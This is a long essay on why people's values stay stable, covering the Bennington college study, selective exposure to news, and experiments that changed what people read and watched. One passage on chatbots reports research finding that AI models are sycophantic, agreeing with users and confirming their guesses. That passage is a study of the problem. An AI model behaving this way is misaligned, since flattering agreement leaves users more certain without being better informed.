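All the students lived in the same small community, yet some changed a great deal and others hardly at all. Newcomb attributed the difference to whose standards each student accepted. A group that people use to form their attitudes or to judge how well they are doing is called a reference group. Hyman (1960), in *Reflections on Reference Groups*, recalls coining the term in a study of how people judge their own status, published at about the same time as Newcomb's book. Newcomb later used the term to restate the Bennington findings.

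People can belong to a group without using it as a reference group. Katz and Lazarsfeld hypothesize that members adopt a group's approved attitudes to the extent that they look to the group as a positive example. They add that members who stray too far from the group's opinions lose status.

At Bennington, liberal students tended to have higher status. Converse reports that the students who changed most were those most involved in college life and most respected by their peers. According to the seminar notes, liberal students were more likely to be leaders, and students felt closer to their more liberal classmates. Popular students may have picked up the college's politics fastest, or liberal politics may have made students popular. Either way, a newcomer who wanted respect had a reason to become more liberal. Courses seem to have mattered less, since students of literature and social science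 ended up only slightly more liberal than students of science and music.

Students who didn't change often took their families as their reference group instead. One told Newcomb that she couldn't compete with the liberals around her and had decided to stick to her father's ideas.

So people choose their surroundings, as in the algebraic model, and also choose which of them to take seriously. A student who cares only about her conservative father's opinion can spend four years at a liberal college under mostly conservative influence.

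Newcomb thought such choices depended on personality as well as current values. In a 1937 textbook that Hyman quotes, he wrote that personality helps determine "whether or not allegiance to 'inherited groups' shall be continued". Lasting differences in a trait such as the need for independence could therefore have led some students to leave their parents' politics and others to keep them.

Newcomb had joined the Socialist Party before he came to Bennington, where he helped organise student political groups and a teachers' union. Some students may therefore have given him the answers they thought he wanted. But that wouldn't explain why their politics were still unusual decades after they left.

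### The women in their forties

Around 1960, Newcomb, Kathryn Koenig, Richard Flacks and Donald Warwick interviewed about 130 of the women whom Newcomb had tested over several years at college. They published the results in *Persistence and change* (1967). About 60 per cent of the women had preferred the Democrat, John F. Kennedy, to the Republican, Richard Nixon, in the 1960 election.

Most people like them preferred Nixon. In a Gallup poll reported in TIME's *Thin Slices*, 62 per cent of college-educated people, 61 per cent of Protestants and 51 per cent of women supported him. The Bennington women were also richer than most college graduates, so these figures probably understate how unusual their politics were. Newcomb also found them less Republican than women of similar background.

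The women were less left-wing in 1960 than Bennington's older students had been in 1936. About 40 per cent of them wanted a Republican president, compared with 15 per cent of those students. Some of that change came from the elections themselves, since Roosevelt won about 61 per cent of the national vote in 1936 and Kennedy just under 50 per cent in 1960.

The most telling result is Converse's report that women who became liberal at college were as stable in their politics as women who had arrived as liberals. If these converts had kept choosing company to suit an unchanging conservative disposition, they should have drifted back. With a learning rate of a = 0.1, the model predicts that about 93 per cent of the change would disappear in 25 years.

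The converts may always have had liberal dispositions that their parents suppressed. Leaving home would then have let those dispositions show, as it may have done for religiousness in the Minnesota twins. But Vassar students had left home too, and 60 per cent of them still supported Landon. The Vassar poll combines all four years, so it could hide some change among older students, but hardly one as large as Bennington's.

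### Husbands and friends

Newcomb found that after graduation many of the women had married men who were less conservative than was usual in their social class and had made friends who shared their politics, rather than returning to the conservative circles they came from. He thought that people choose reference groups partly because they already agree with them, and that those groups then help to keep their attitudes in place.

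Women who had married conservatives were more likely to be conservative in 1960. Newcomb's account predicts this, but so do two others. A woman whose liberalism was already fading might have been more willing to marry a conservative. Or a woman whose politics had never changed much at college might have married the sort of man she would have married anyway. In both cases, the couple's politics would match without the husband having influenced his wife.

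Comparing women who had the same score at graduation does not help much either. Suppose that no woman's politics ever change and that husbands have no influence. Each woman's true position correlates at 0.6 with her husband's, only because she chose him, and 65 per cent of the variation in college questionnaire scores is real. If a researcher then predicts the women's later politics from their college scores and their husbands' politics, the husbands' politics get a standardised weight of about 0.27, compared with 0.67 for the college scores. The husbands' politics improve the prediction only because they provide information about the wives' politics that the questionnaire missed.

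To show that husbands had an influence, researchers would need to measure the women's politics shortly before their weddings and several times afterwards. Newcomb's measurements were more than twenty years apart.

### The women in their sixties

For a third round of interviews, Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb reached more than 300 of the women by telephone. About three-quarters preferred the Democrat, Walter Mondale, to Ronald Reagan in the 1984 election, compared with about a quarter of college-educated women of the same age. The gap was about as wide as the one between Bennington's older students and their parents in 1936.

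The researchers also estimated the women's rank-order stability. To correct for noise in the answers, they used structural equation models, which treat several answers as imperfect measures of one underlying attitude. The less consistent the answers are, the more noise the model estimates. For example, if scores from two surveys correlate at 0.50 and 65 per cent of the variation in each is real, the underlying correlation is 0.50 / 0.65, or about 0.77.

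That is about the figure Alwin and colleagues reported for the women's political attitudes between the end of college and 1984. It implies that agreement with their earlier attitudes fell by about 0.6 per cent a year, compared with roughly 2 per cent for Dutch adults' values.

People who had never been to Bennington could be nearly as stable. The seminar notes also cover a 1999 study by David Sears and Carolyn Funk, who followed 1,272 highly intelligent Americans from 1940, when they were about 30, to 1977. Their party loyalty and ideology correlated at about 0.80 between one survey and the next, at least ten years apart, and at 0.65 over the full 37 years. If noise lowered all these correlations equally and the three gaps between surveys are treated as the same length, the true correlation over 37 years was roughly 0.73. So the Bennington women's stability wasn't exceptional, but it was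 unusual that so many of them had recently changed sides and then kept their new politics about as well as other people kept views they had held for longer.

Events after college may have helped the women keep their politics. A woman who became a liberal in 1936 lived through the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War, and either could have strengthened her politics whoever she spent time with. To account for this, the researchers planned to compare the women with national samples from 16 election surveys between 1952 and 1984, according to a grant record from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). That comparison can show whether the women's politics changed with the country's or separately, but not whether their friends protected them from the country's influence.

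The Bennington women were also a small and privileged group at an unusual college. *Gender differential effect of college on political orientation*, a 2023 study, cites some research in which students elsewhere became more liberal at college and some that found no effect on their political identification. It also cites evidence that when students' politics do change at college, the changes tend to last into old age.

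### Like-minded company or stubbornness?

In a 1990 review, Sears pointed out that attitudes can stay the same because people resist pressure to change or because they meet very little of it. Newcomb relied mostly on the second explanation. He argued that the women met little pressure because they had surrounded themselves with people who agreed with them.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because the women changed so quickly at college. Support for Landon was 62 per cent among first-years and 15 per cent among students who had been there about two and a half years longer. Even if nobody around them had supported Landon, they would have had to close about 43 per cent of the gap between themselves and their surroundings every year. If they had remained that easy to influence, a correlation of 0.77 after 46 years would have required about 99 per cent of their later surroundings to match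 their values, and few people's lives are that uniform.

The women must therefore have become much harder to influence after college, as the idea that youth is an especially open period would predict. How much their husbands and friends helped keep their politics stable depends on the size of that change. If the women later closed 2 per cent of the gap each year, about 70 per cent of their surroundings had to match their politics. If they closed only 0.6 per cent, they would have been just as stable in average company. The Bennington data don't show which is closer to the truth.

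Still, the Bennington study provides evidence that the studies of twins, trainees and couples don't. A new environment changed the women's politics, and they later generally chose company that matched their new politics, as we would expect if people choose company by their current values. The Vietnam draft lottery also changed young men's politics, but it gave them no new community, and most of the effect faded.

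Doug McAdam found a similar pattern among volunteers for Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. He compared 212 people who took part with 118 who applied but didn't go. According to the seminar notes, the two groups had similar attitudes beforehand. Because everyone in both groups had chosen to apply, the comparison deals with selection better than the Bennington study could. The volunteers remained more politically active for decades, and activism had more influence on whom they married and what work they did. Those who kept in touch with other volunteers were the most active, although the most committed people may also have been the most likely to keep in touch.

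## How strongly do people prefer information that agrees with them?

If people protect their values by choosing their surroundings, as Newcomb thought the Bennington women did, their choice of news should show it, because newspapers are much easier to change than friends or husbands. Researchers have studied selective exposure, which means choosing information that agrees with what one already believes, since the 1940s.

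Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign and found that committed voters mostly heard from their own side. In 1957 Leon Festinger offered a reason in his theory of cognitive dissonance. He argued that conflicting thoughts are uncomfortable, so people who have committed to an opinion look for information that supports it and neglect information that doesn't.

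Jonathan Freedman and David Sears reviewed the evidence in 1965 and weren't convinced, because experiments that let people choose freely contradicted Festinger about as often as they supported him. They accepted that people mostly hear from their own side in daily life, but thought this was because agreeable information surrounds them. They called this pattern de facto selective exposure. A farmer who reads the local paper and talks to other farmers will hear mostly one view of farm subsidies without looking for it, and will keep hearing it even if he changes his mind.

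### The choice task

In the standard experiment, people first state an opinion, make a decision or report a habit such as smoking. The experimenter then offers them titles or summaries of articles, usually half for their position and half against, and counts which ones they pick. In a 1961 study by Adams, for example, mothers said whether heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development, then overwhelmingly chose to hear a speech that supported their view.

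*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies of this preference, with just under 8,000 participants. The average preference for agreeable information was d = 0.36, or about a third of a standard deviation. Multiplying d by 1.81 and raising e to the result converts it to odds of 1.92 to 1. If 100 people were each offered one article on either side, about 66 would therefore pick the one they agree with.

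The preference varied a good deal with the circumstances. The percentages below apply the same conversion to the published values of d.

| Condition | d | Would pick the agreeable article |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.36 | 66% |
| Issue connected to lasting values, such as abortion | 0.51 | 72% |
| Issue not connected to values | 0.24 | 61% |
| Closed-minded people | 0.69 | 78% |
| Open-minded people | 0.11 | 55% |
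| People unsure of their view | 0.45 | 69% |
| People confident of their view | 0.23 | 60% |
| Articles by novices or peers | about 0 | 50% |
| Agreeable articles more useful for the task | 0.54 | 73% |
| Opposing articles more useful for the task | −0.39 | 33% |

People who expected to debate an issue, for instance, wanted to know the other side's arguments. This reversal comes from only 11 groups of participants, and the figures for open- and closed-minded people come from six groups each. The result for values is based on far more groups, and it matters most here because it means people are choosiest about the information most likely to affect their values. Commitment had a similar effect. In studies that compared levels of commitment, the preference for agreeing information was 0.43 among highly committed people and 0.15 among uncommitted ones.

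Hart and colleagues also found a weaker preference among people who had just received support for their view (0.16) than among those who had received neither support nor challenge (0.38). That would work against the value loop, since agreeable surroundings would make people less inclined to seek more agreement. But support made no difference in the studies that varied it directly.

A preference of 66 to 34 wouldn't slow change very much. If agreeable articles match the reader's position and opposing ones are equally far on the other side of the average, then s, the share of information that matches the reader in the algebraic model, is 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32. At a learning rate of a = 0.1, the reader's distance from the average would halve in 9.8 years, compared with 6.6 years if they chose articles at random.

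Journals tend to favour striking results, so an average of published studies can be too high. Hart and colleagues saw no sign of this bias when they plotted effects against sample size. Dissertations even showed a much larger preference (1.00) than journal articles (0.35), though only seven of the 300 groups came from dissertations. The long dispute over Festinger's theory may have made journals unusually willing to publish null results.

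Newer corrections for publication bias tend to reduce effects more. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta‐analyses in medicine* (2024) reports that correction lowered the median effect in psychology from d = 0.37 to 0.26. A cut of that size would reduce the 66 people in 100 to about 61. No later meta-analysis of the choice task seems to have replaced Hart's, so it is hard to say whether the estimate for selective exposure should be cut by that much. Hart's samples, though, may have biased the result downward, because 84 per cent of the groups were university students and the few groups of other adults showed a stronger preference.

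### Seeking agreement, avoiding disagreement and trusting a source

The choice task can't easily separate a liking for agreement from a dislike of disagreement, because picking one article often means passing over another. The difference matters outside the laboratory. A conservative who reads ten conservative articles and five liberal ones is seeking agreement but still meets the other side's arguments, while one who reads five conservative articles and no liberal ones may never meet them.

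The result for articles by novices could be a sign of avoidance, since weak opposing arguments are no threat and people had no reason to avoid them. But these studies nearly always lowered the quality of both sides together, so people may simply have seen little value in weak support.

Records of web browsing suggest that people seek agreement more than they avoid disagreement. *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) found that visitors to the conservative site rushlimbaugh.com were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited the New York Times site, and visitors to the liberal site thinkprogress.org were more likely to have visited Fox News. They may have gone to these news sites to find something to be angry about, but they still saw the coverage there.

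People also choose sources because they trust them. Someone who watches Fox News because she thinks the other channels get their facts wrong wants accurate information, but her viewing looks the same as that of someone who wants reassurance. Trust differs greatly by party. In a 2019 Pew survey of trust in 30 outlets, described in eMarketer's *Is Part of Your Audience in a Media Bubble*, six outlets were each trusted by at least half of Democrats, and only one by at least half of Republicans. Trust in particular outlets can't fully explain the preference in the choice task, where the two sides usually had equally expert sources, but people may still have found the article they agreed with more believable.

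Habit and entertainment also affect what people watch. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, argue that the non-political attractions of partisan channels draw in viewers who don't fully share their slant. About one American in seven watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month. According to a summary of their findings, weak partisans, independents and supporters of the other party make up over half of the audience. Few viewers who share a channel's politics also watch channels from the other side. The channel is more likely to change the politics of its less partisan viewers than to preserve them.

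### What people read and watch

Gentzkow and Shapiro measured how far conservatives and liberals use different news sources. For each outlet, they calculated the share of its politically committed users who were conservative. The average conservative's news sites had an audience that was 60.6 per cent conservative, compared with 53.1 per cent for the average liberal's. They call the difference, 7.5 points, the isolation index. It would be 100 if the two groups never used the same sites and 0 if they used the same ones equally.

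| Where people meet news or opinions | Isolation index |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Cable television news | 3.3 |
| Online news | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Workplace | 16.8 |
| Neighbourhood | 18.7 |
| Family | 24.3 |
| People they trust | 30.3 |

The index corresponds to s in the algebraic model, so s is 0.075 for online news and about 0.3 for trusted friends. If all of a person's influences matched them only as closely as online news does, the person's distance from the average would halve in 7.1 years, barely longer than with no selection. If the influences matched them as closely as trusted friends do, the halving would take 9.6 years.

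The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between friends and news. The survey of personal ties asked only about people whom respondents were fairly sure were strongly liberal or strongly conservative, which leaves out moderate friends. The news figures are from 2008 and 2009, and they describe an outlet's audience rather than its content.

Later browsing data show more separation between Democrats and Republicans, but still substantial overlap. Guess (2021), in *(Almost) Everything in Moderation*, found that their online news diets overlapped by nearly 65 per cent in 2015 and roughly 50 per cent in 2016. A small group of partisans accounted for a disproportionate share of the traffic to slanted sites.

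One-sided news diets are more common on television than online. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2022) used panels that recorded what tens of thousands of Americans watched and browsed between 2016 and 2019. It defined a diet as one-sided if at least half of a person's news time in a month went to sources on one political side. About 17 per cent of Americans had one-sided television diets and 4 per cent had one-sided online diets. The television figure counts CNN as left-leaning. It drops to about 9 per cent if only MSNBC counts as left-leaning and the threshold rises to three-quarters of news time.

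Only about one in four one-sided television diets lasted six months, and only about one in twenty online diets did. These figures overstate how much people change, because someone who goes from 55 per cent Fox News one month to 45 per cent the next counts as having dropped the diet. Even so, a value loop needs decades of matching information, and few people seem to keep up a one-sided diet for even a year.

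Most people's news looks mixed largely because they don't follow much of it. *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues) found that news makes up at most 14.2 per cent of Americans' daily media use, and that most of that is television. People with little interest in politics get their news from broadcast bulletins or web portals that serve everyone. They also come across news while doing something else, which researchers call incidental exposure. Search engines make people's news more mixed too. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) found that visitors who reached a news site through Google were more politically varied than those who arrived by other routes.

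People who want a lot of political news can get it from sources made for them. In the data from Muise and colleagues, the average American had a fairly mixed television news diet, but the 21 per cent with the most partisan diets accounted for 64 per cent of all the time spent watching television news. Television also makes a one-sided diet easier to maintain, since there are few channels and viewers tend to stay with the one they know. About 26 per cent of people aged 55 or over had one-sided television diets, compared with 7 per cent of those under 25, so studies of students may miss much of the selective exposure that happens later in life.

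### What feeds and search engines show

On social media, software decides much of what people see. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) used aggregated data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. It compared the political news that friends, pages and groups made available to users, the news that appeared in their feeds, and the news they clicked on, shared or otherwise reacted to. The gap between liberals and conservatives was already wide in the news available to them, wider in the news they saw, and widest in the news they reacted to.

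Researchers disagree about whether Facebook's ranking caused the second step. A letter in *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), argues that ranking didn't increase segregation overall. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* cites an experiment from the same research programme in which users saw less political content from like-minded sources when their feed was ranked than when it was chronological.

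Most of these studies treat every article from an outlet as equally slanted. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, instead used a language model to rate the slant of about a million articles that 100 American outlets published in 2019. Two-thirds of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet. For example, a Democrat and a Republican can both read the New York Times on Facebook but see different columnists. Measuring slant by article made the measured gap between what Democrats and Republicans read on Facebook 50 per cent larger. Older studies, including Gentzkow and Shapiro's, may therefore somewhat overstate how mixed people's news reading is.

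Braghieri and colleagues attribute 82 per cent of that gap to what appeared in people's feeds, and the rest to what they picked from them. This resembles the de facto exposure that Freedman and Sears described, except that users helped to build their feeds by adding friends and following pages. Some of those choices are years old. Someone whose politics have changed since then will keep seeing content that suited their old views until they follow new pages or the ranking adjusts to what they now click on.

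Google's results depend much less on people's past choices, and their current choices matter more. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) recorded which results Americans saw and which they followed in 2018 and 2020. The slant of the results differed only slightly and inconsistently between Democrats and Republicans. But Republicans were more likely than independents to follow links to right-leaning sources, even after the researchers accounted for what people had searched for. In their overall news reading, strong partisans on both sides favoured sources that shared their politics in both years.

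### Asking questions that contain the answer

People can also select information by how they word a question. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 768 people what they believed about six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and then what search term they would use to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9 and 34 per cent of the terms leaned one way, such as "caffeine health risks". The direction of the terms correlated with people's beliefs at 0.13 to 0.24. When another group chose a food whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34, though only 8 per cent said they had been trying to confirm what they thought.

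Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned people to search Google for opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the groups' beliefs differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the topic. To check whether the phrases themselves caused this, the researchers gave another group different phrases about caffeine but the same search results, and the difference disappeared. ChatGPT's answers to opposing questions moved beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy apart by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers acknowledged the other side.

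Search results can change what people believe about such topics. People's beliefs have a weaker effect on what they search for, because about two-thirds or more of the search terms on every topic were neutral. These are also beliefs about facts, which people may give up more readily than their values. The effect of beliefs on searches could be stronger in politics. *Searching for affirmation* (2025) found that people with opposing attitudes used different vocabulary in their Google searches and got results that matched their attitudes. The effect was smaller without personalisation but didn't disappear.

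Chatbots are becoming an important source of information. In desktop browsing data from *How Americans Spend Their Time Online* (Lazer, Ozturan and colleagues, 2026), people spent 2.9 per cent of their online time on tools such as ChatGPT and 2.5 per cent on news. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) suggests that users may, without realising it, word their prompts and provide context in ways that select information they agree with. A conversation also gives them more chances than a search box to reveal what they think.

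Many chatbots are sycophantic: they tend to agree with the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that this biases the selection of evidence people see. In its experiment, people tried to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Randomly chosen examples included some that fitted the true rule but not the person's guess, which gave people a reason to reconsider. A standard GPT model behaved much like one instructed to confirm the guess, so its users became more certain without getting closer to the rule. Memory may make this worse, since *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often agree more when they have access to past interactions with the user.

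However, *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which people resisted opposing views less when they came from a chatbot than from a person, because they saw the chatbot as better informed and less biased. Someone who would never watch a channel that favors the other side might therefore listen to that channel's arguments from a chatbot, if the chatbot presents them.

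## Does changing what people read and watch change what they value?

If agreeable information keeps people's attitudes stable, replacing it should make those attitudes less stable. If the attitudes don't change, either something else is keeping them stable or the new information had too little time to work. Researchers have tested this by changing the news sources of randomly chosen people, who otherwise differ from the rest only by chance. If people then went back to their old sources, that would show their own choices undoing the influence of the new ones.

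### Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users during the 2020 American election. For three months, about half of them saw fewer posts from friends, pages and groups who shared their politics. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2 per cent of what these users saw, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group. Politically neutral sources filled most of the gap, and posts from the other side rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent.

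The change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including ideological extremity, opinions on issues, belief in false claims and hostility towards the other party. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

However, political posts make up only about 7 per cent of what a typical American user sees on Facebook. At that rate, the treated users saw about six like-minded political posts a day instead of ten.

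### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested a much stronger intervention in September 2020. They told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and little or no CNN or MSNBC. The 763 participants watched Fox for about 14 hours a week, and 92 per cent called themselves Republicans, according to CJR (2022). The researchers offered 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN in the evenings for four weeks and quizzed them on what they had seen. These viewers watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week and got an average of 12.4 of 15 quiz questions right.

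Three days after the payments ended, the CNN group was less likely than the control group to think that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, or that Donald Trump's campaign was taking serious precautions against Covid at its rallies. They also rated Trump 3 points lower on a "feeling thermometer", which asks people how warmly they feel towards someone. Their votes didn't change. Their attitudes to policing, climate change and race also stayed largely the same, according to Lempinen (2022) in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*.

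Broockman and Kalla attribute the shift to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which each channel leaves out news that is bad for its own side. This fits the largest effect they described to Picot, which was that the CNN group became 0.20 standard deviations more doubtful that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad.

People can learn such things without changing their values. A viewer who cares about order and competence may think less of Trump after hearing about his handling of the pandemic while still judging him by the same standards. According to a heading in Lempinen's article, the news changed viewers' opinions "but not their values", although the results under that heading concern only political attitudes.

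### Opposing voices on Twitter and Facebook

*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 experiment that offered Twitter users $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the opposing political side. Republicans offered the liberal account became more conservative on ten policy questions, by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.11 standard deviations. Democrats offered the conservative account didn't change significantly.

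Only 57 per cent of the Republicans agreed to follow the account, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. Bail and colleagues estimated it at 0.60 points for people who answered every question about the posts correctly. But only 53 Republicans did so, and the calculation assumes that the account had no effect on anyone who paid less attention.

If opposing messages really harden people's views, choosing agreeable news can't be what protects those views. However, Bail and colleagues couldn't identify what caused the effect. They mention that seeing more politics of any kind, or a dislike of political elites, might have had the same result.

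In early 2018, Levy (2020, *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*) invited some American Facebook users to subscribe to up to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC, and others to subscribe to up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News, without paying them to do so. Of the 37,494 people who completed the first survey, 17,635 answered another about two months later. Nearly half of those offered outlets from the opposing political side subscribed to at least one.

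Political opinions didn't change, but hostility between the parties fell slightly. Among people who took up the offer, subscribing to outlets from the opposing political side rather than their own narrowed the gap between how warmly they felt toward their own party and the other party by about 1 degree on a 100-degree scale. Americans' average gap had grown by 4 to 11 degrees between 1996 and 2016, depending on which surveys are counted.

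*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* notes that Levy's and Bail's results point in different directions and that Levy used news outlets rather than opinion leaders. People may resist a news report less than a politician's taunt. The two studies' clearest results also concerned different outcomes, feelings about the parties for Levy and policy for Bail.

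### Switching X's ranking on and off

In the summer of 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between a feed ranked by the company's algorithm and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and far fewer posts by news organisations.

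About 1,200 of these people had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the ranked one became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of views about policy priorities and current events. For example, 41 per cent of them had a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

People who switched the other way, from the ranked feed to the chronological one, kept their opinions. Neither switch changed party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

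A more targeted change can shift hostility. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down people's X feeds. This affected how people felt about the two parties.

### Which attitudes moved

The table gives the results for everyone offered each change, whether or not they took it up. A dash means the outcome wasn't among the study's main results.

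| Change in news diet | Beliefs about current events | Opinions on issues | Feelings about parties and politicians | Party loyalty or vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook | No effect | No effect | No effect | No significant effect |
| CNN for Fox viewers | Several shifted | Little change on policing, climate or race | Trump 3 points lower | No effect on vote |
| Opposing accounts on Twitter | – | Republicans 0.11 SD more conservative | – | – |
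| Opposing rather than agreeable outlets on Facebook | – | No effect | 0.03 SD less hostile | – |
| X's ranked feed switched on | – | 0.12 SD more conservative | No effect | No effect |

Beliefs and opinions tied to the month's news changed most easily, and party loyalty didn't change at all. None of these studies lists basic values, such as tradition or equality, among its main outcomes. Values are probably at least as hard to change as party loyalty, but that is a guess based on how slowly they change in surveys.

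### When the experiment ended

Most of the Fox viewers went back to Fox once the payments stopped. Two months later, most of the effects had faded, and Broockman and Kalla link this to the viewers' return to Fox, according to News Literacy Matters' *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes* (2022). This is the most direct evidence in these studies that people's own choices can undo an outside influence.

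The effect may have faded for reasons other than the return to Fox. The viewers might have forgotten what they learned even if they had stayed with CNN, and by late November the election was over. A group paid to keep watching CNN would have settled this. The CNN group also had only about 300 people, so an effect that had halved would have been hard to distinguish from no effect.

The viewers went back to Fox even though they thought less of it than before. Their opinion of CNN hadn't improved, and habit and entertainment probably mattered too. Four weeks had barely changed their politics, so either a fixed disposition or their current values would have led them back, and their return doesn't show which one did.

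By contrast, few of Levy's participants cancelled their new subscriptions within two weeks, and the subscriptions still affected the slant of the news sites they visited after twelve weeks, though less than at first. Keeping a subscription takes no effort, whereas a Fox viewer has to skip a favourite programme every evening to keep watching CNN. People seem to tolerate opposing news when it arrives by default, even if they don't seek it out.

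Some people resist changes to what they see. Nyhan's treated users were more likely than the control group to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, though they didn't report turning to like-minded outlets elsewhere to compensate. Other people block accounts from the opposing side, and *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* identifies this as a cause of political sorting there. Facebook's software also does some of the selecting. Levy found that it showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets than from agreeable ones, even when they had subscribed to both.

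On X, people's own choices preserved the outside influence of the ranked feed. Those who switched to it began following more accounts run by conservative activists. As a result, their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the ranking off has no effect, and Gauthier and colleagues think this is because users have by then chosen to follow the accounts it showed them.

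That resembles selection by current values, in which a change in someone's views alters what they later choose to see. But people may have followed the new accounts because they had just discovered them, rather than because their values had changed. Users who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed may also respond differently from those who hadn't. The study had no follow-up survey after the seven weeks, so it can't show how long the new opinions lasted.

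### Why "no effect" is hard to interpret

Under the algebraic model of the value loop, a short experiment should find only a small effect. In the Facebook study, the match between users and their feeds (like-minded posts minus opposing ones) fell from 0.33 to 0.08. If Facebook were people's only influence and they closed a tenth of the gap between themselves and their surroundings each year, someone one standard deviation from the average would have moved by about 0.006 standard deviations after three months. Someone as impressionable as the Bennington students, who closed about 43 per cent of the gap each year, would have moved by only 0.03. The study could rule out effects of 0.12, so its result is compatible with a value loop that works slowly over decades.

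Partial compliance is easier to deal with. If half the people offered a subscription accept it, and the offer does nothing to the rest, the effect on those who accept is twice the average across everyone offered it. But people who accept may be unusually open to the other side, so the doubled figure needn't apply to everyone.

People may also discount news from a source they distrust. The Fox viewers had heard Trump attack CNN for years, yet they still learned from it. Distrust may still explain why they changed their minds about particular events more than about politics in general.

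Years of earlier exposure could matter more. Someone who has watched 14 hours of Fox a week for ten years has seen about 7,300 hours of it, and the experiment added 23 hours of CNN. If people weigh new information against everything they have already seen, 23 hours will have little effect. The results from X fit this, since only people new to the ranked feed changed. But Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect of their experiment depended on how long people had been on Facebook.

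Small effects may still matter across a whole electorate. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, compared places where Fox has a more convenient channel number with places where its number is less convenient. They estimate that watching an extra 2.5 minutes a week because of the channel's position raised the Republican vote share among those viewers by 0.3 percentage points. An experiment with 763 people could not detect a change that small.

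### How much stability could news explain?

The Fox viewers' opinions moved faster than the model's slow learning rate allows, and then faded quickly. Fast fading limits how much such effects can build up. Suppose that every four weeks, people's opinions of Trump move halfway to the level their current viewing would eventually produce. The 3-point drop would then have been half of the eventual effect, and switching to CNN permanently would have lowered Trump's rating by about 6 points. About three-quarters of the 3-point drop would have disappeared within two months of returning to Fox, roughly as Broockman and Kalla describe. On these assumptions, watching Fox raised its viewers' opinion of Trump by a few points, and most of their support for him came from something else.

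Values change more slowly, and the model gives only an upper limit for them. Suppose news supplies a fifth of all the influence on a person, the rest comes from average surroundings, and the learning rate is a tenth per year. If people choose news as selectively as they choose articles in the laboratory, the distance between their values and the average halves in 7.1 years, compared with 6.6 if they choose at random. If all their news matches their values perfectly, it halves in 8.3 years. To match the slow change seen in Dutch adults, about four-fifths of all influences would have to fit the person, and news could supply at most a quarter of those.

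The share could be larger for the minority who watch partisan television for hours every day, and smaller for the many people who hardly follow the news. These experiments also changed only what people read and watched. A Fox viewer who spent September watching CNN still had the same spouse, friends and church, and if those kept the viewer's values stable, changing the news alone would have had little effect.

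## How do closed religious communities pass on their values?

Some religious communities shape their members' marriages, friendships, work and news, as well as their children's schooling. They also limit outside contact and mark who belongs, practices known as boundary maintenance. In effect, the adults choose experiences for their children before the children have settled values of their own.

The Old Order Amish are the best-documented case. They descend from Anabaptists, who broke with Europe's state churches in the 1500s by insisting that baptism was only for people old enough to choose it. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* puts the number of horse-and-buggy Amish in North America, including those outside the Old Order, at 421,200. The Amish live in congregations of 20 to 40 households, each with its own code of conduct, the Ordnung.

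### What each practice controls

| Practice | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Amish schools that end after eighth grade, at about 14 | Classmates, teachers and ideas in adolescence |
| Pennsylvania Dutch, a German dialect, as the first language | Whom people talk to most easily |
| Plain dress | How strangers treat them, and whether they can go anywhere unnoticed |
| Limits on cars, electricity and media | How far they travel and what reaches them at home |
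| Marriage within the church | Their closest companion, and their children's other parent |
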